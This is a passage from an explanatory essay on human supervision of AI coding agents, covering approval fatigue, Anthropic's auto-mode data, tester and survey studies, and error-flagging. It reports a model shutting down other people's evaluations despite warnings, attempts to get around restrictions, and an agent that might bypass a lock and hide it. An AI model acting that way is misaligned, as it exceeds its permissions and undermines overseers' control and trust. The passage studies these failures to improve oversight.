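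The rate per task still falls, from 0.2% to 0.12%. If clerks used to handle the other 9,000 tasks and made mistakes more often than that, the company as a whole is safer. It is less safe if the extra tasks are new, or if mistakes in them can do more damage, for example when an agent that used to list unpaid invoices starts paying them.

### How people supervise coding agents now

Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where people first adopted agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code and from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

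But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic infers that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and that this can be effective oversight.

That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. An interruption can also come too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

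These figures show how supervision changes as users gain experience, which is different from how it changes as agents improve. People who distrust Claude may also stop using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic's records of its own staff provide more direct evidence on agent improvement. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they had stopped noticing some of its errors. The success rate can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

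### Approving without looking

Claude Code used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

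A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

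The automatic checks that Anthropic offers as an alternative blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six of the commands that these checks allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published the results to justify making automatic checks the default on several of its plans. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Low stakes could explain why they caught so little overall, but less easily why they caught less as the session went on. That decline fits Bainbridge's account, though it shows the effect of many uneventful requests rather than of a more dependable agent.

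People do pay attention to some questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need changing more often than commands, but they also give people something to judge before the details accumulate.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also found gaps in review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can miss the resulting harm because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review.

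In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents also approved more requests. Knowing the danger apparently does not make people check more, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues excluded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly.

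Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues advise people who build agents not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

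One response is to set limits in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising when they configure an agent and plan its work. However, Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review. Participants also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. Advance limits therefore need as much testing as any other safeguard, especially when the person writing them cannot foresee what the agent will try.

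### A better-aligned model that may be riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that it was the best-aligned model the company had released on essentially every measure, but that it probably also posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model before it.

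Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. It gives three reasons for the greater risk. A more capable model does more harm when it misunderstands a request or pursues a bad goal. It also tends to solve problems in ways that are harder for ordinary users to follow. And because it can work productively with more autonomy and access, people have an incentive to supervise it less closely.

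Anthropic's own staff responded to that incentive. They saw what the company called "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" and often gave the model more access and less frequent human contact than its predecessors had. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that was no longer useful. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's.

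Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. But it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. An earlier 24-hour test had missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because it included too few long tasks. Anthropic discovered that behaviour only by monitoring the model in use, so relaxing supervision because of good early results would have been a mistake.

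The system card's claim about overall risk is a judgement, and Anthropic does not estimate how much of the increase comes from looser supervision. The model could have caused some of the same incidents under close supervision. The argument applies to alignment as much as to reliability, since people may also trust a better-aligned agent with more. A company can offset this by keeping the agent's access and workload the same for a while after an upgrade.

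### Agents that direct attention to their doubts

Reliability might also improve supervision. If an agent can identify its doubtful results, it can send only those to a person. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that handles the half of its work it is most confident about and passes the other half to a human reviewer.

Suppose the invoice agent still makes 20 errors in 10,000 tasks, but flags the 500 tasks it is least sure of, and 16 of the errors are in those tasks. If the finance manager reads the flagged tasks carefully and misses 20% of their errors, about 7 errors get through instead of 12. Reading 500 tasks chosen at random would turn up about one error.

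Flagging also makes the manager's job less monotonous, since about one flagged task in 31 is wrong, compared with one in 500 overall. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Flagging raises the proportion of real errors among the tasks the manager sees without adding any errors.

Some developers would welcome this kind of selective attention. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But the most common worry, which 13 respondents shared, was subtle bugs that pass review, and an agent will not flag such a bug if it does not notice it.

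In a study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study did not test whether the questions led people to catch more errors. In benchmarks, newer agents were not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

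Flagging works best against honest mistakes. An agent that gets around the controller's lock can correctly expect to finish its task, so the company would also have to ask the agent whether it has permission. The company could not rely on the answer if the agent had something to hide.

### Higher requirements for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A bad suggestion may be only an annoyance if a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, but every failure has consequences if nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

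The invented figures show how quickly the required reliability can rise. If the company has 10,000 tasks and reviewers miss 60% of errors, the agent's error rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.03% to keep the number of errors that get through at 2. Without any review, it has to fall to 0.02%. Tasks where errors can do more damage would need an even lower rate.

An agent's real autonomy is hard to judge. A tool that asks permission for every command has almost as much autonomy as one that never asks if its users approve nearly everything without reading it. A company should therefore base its requirements on how many errors its reviewers catch, which it can measure by occasionally inserting harmless test cases, as Anthropic did with the testers.

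Rabanser and colleagues warn, however, that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, or use good scores to justify deploying an agent too soon. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed also wanted more than reliability. In more than half of the responses about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, they asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

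### Did fewer checks lead to more harm?

Records of approvals and interruptions show what people did, but not what would have happened if they had checked more. Skipping many of those checks may have done no harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by customers' agents were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result later.

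The comparison that comes closest to measuring actual harm favours less human approval. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Because the study compares two kinds of check, it cannot show what happens when people check less and nothing replaces their checks.

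Flagged sessions are also a selected group. If Anthropic's systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, so the automatic group would have the higher rate instead. Those flagging rates are invented, because Anthropic does not give the real ones. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in the tasks they attempted and in how much damage their agents could do.

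In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign teams to versions of the same agent with different error rates and keep the number of approval requests equal. They would then insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions and count how many each team stopped. To include the effect of growing trust on workload, they would also have to follow the teams for months and let them decide how much to delegate.
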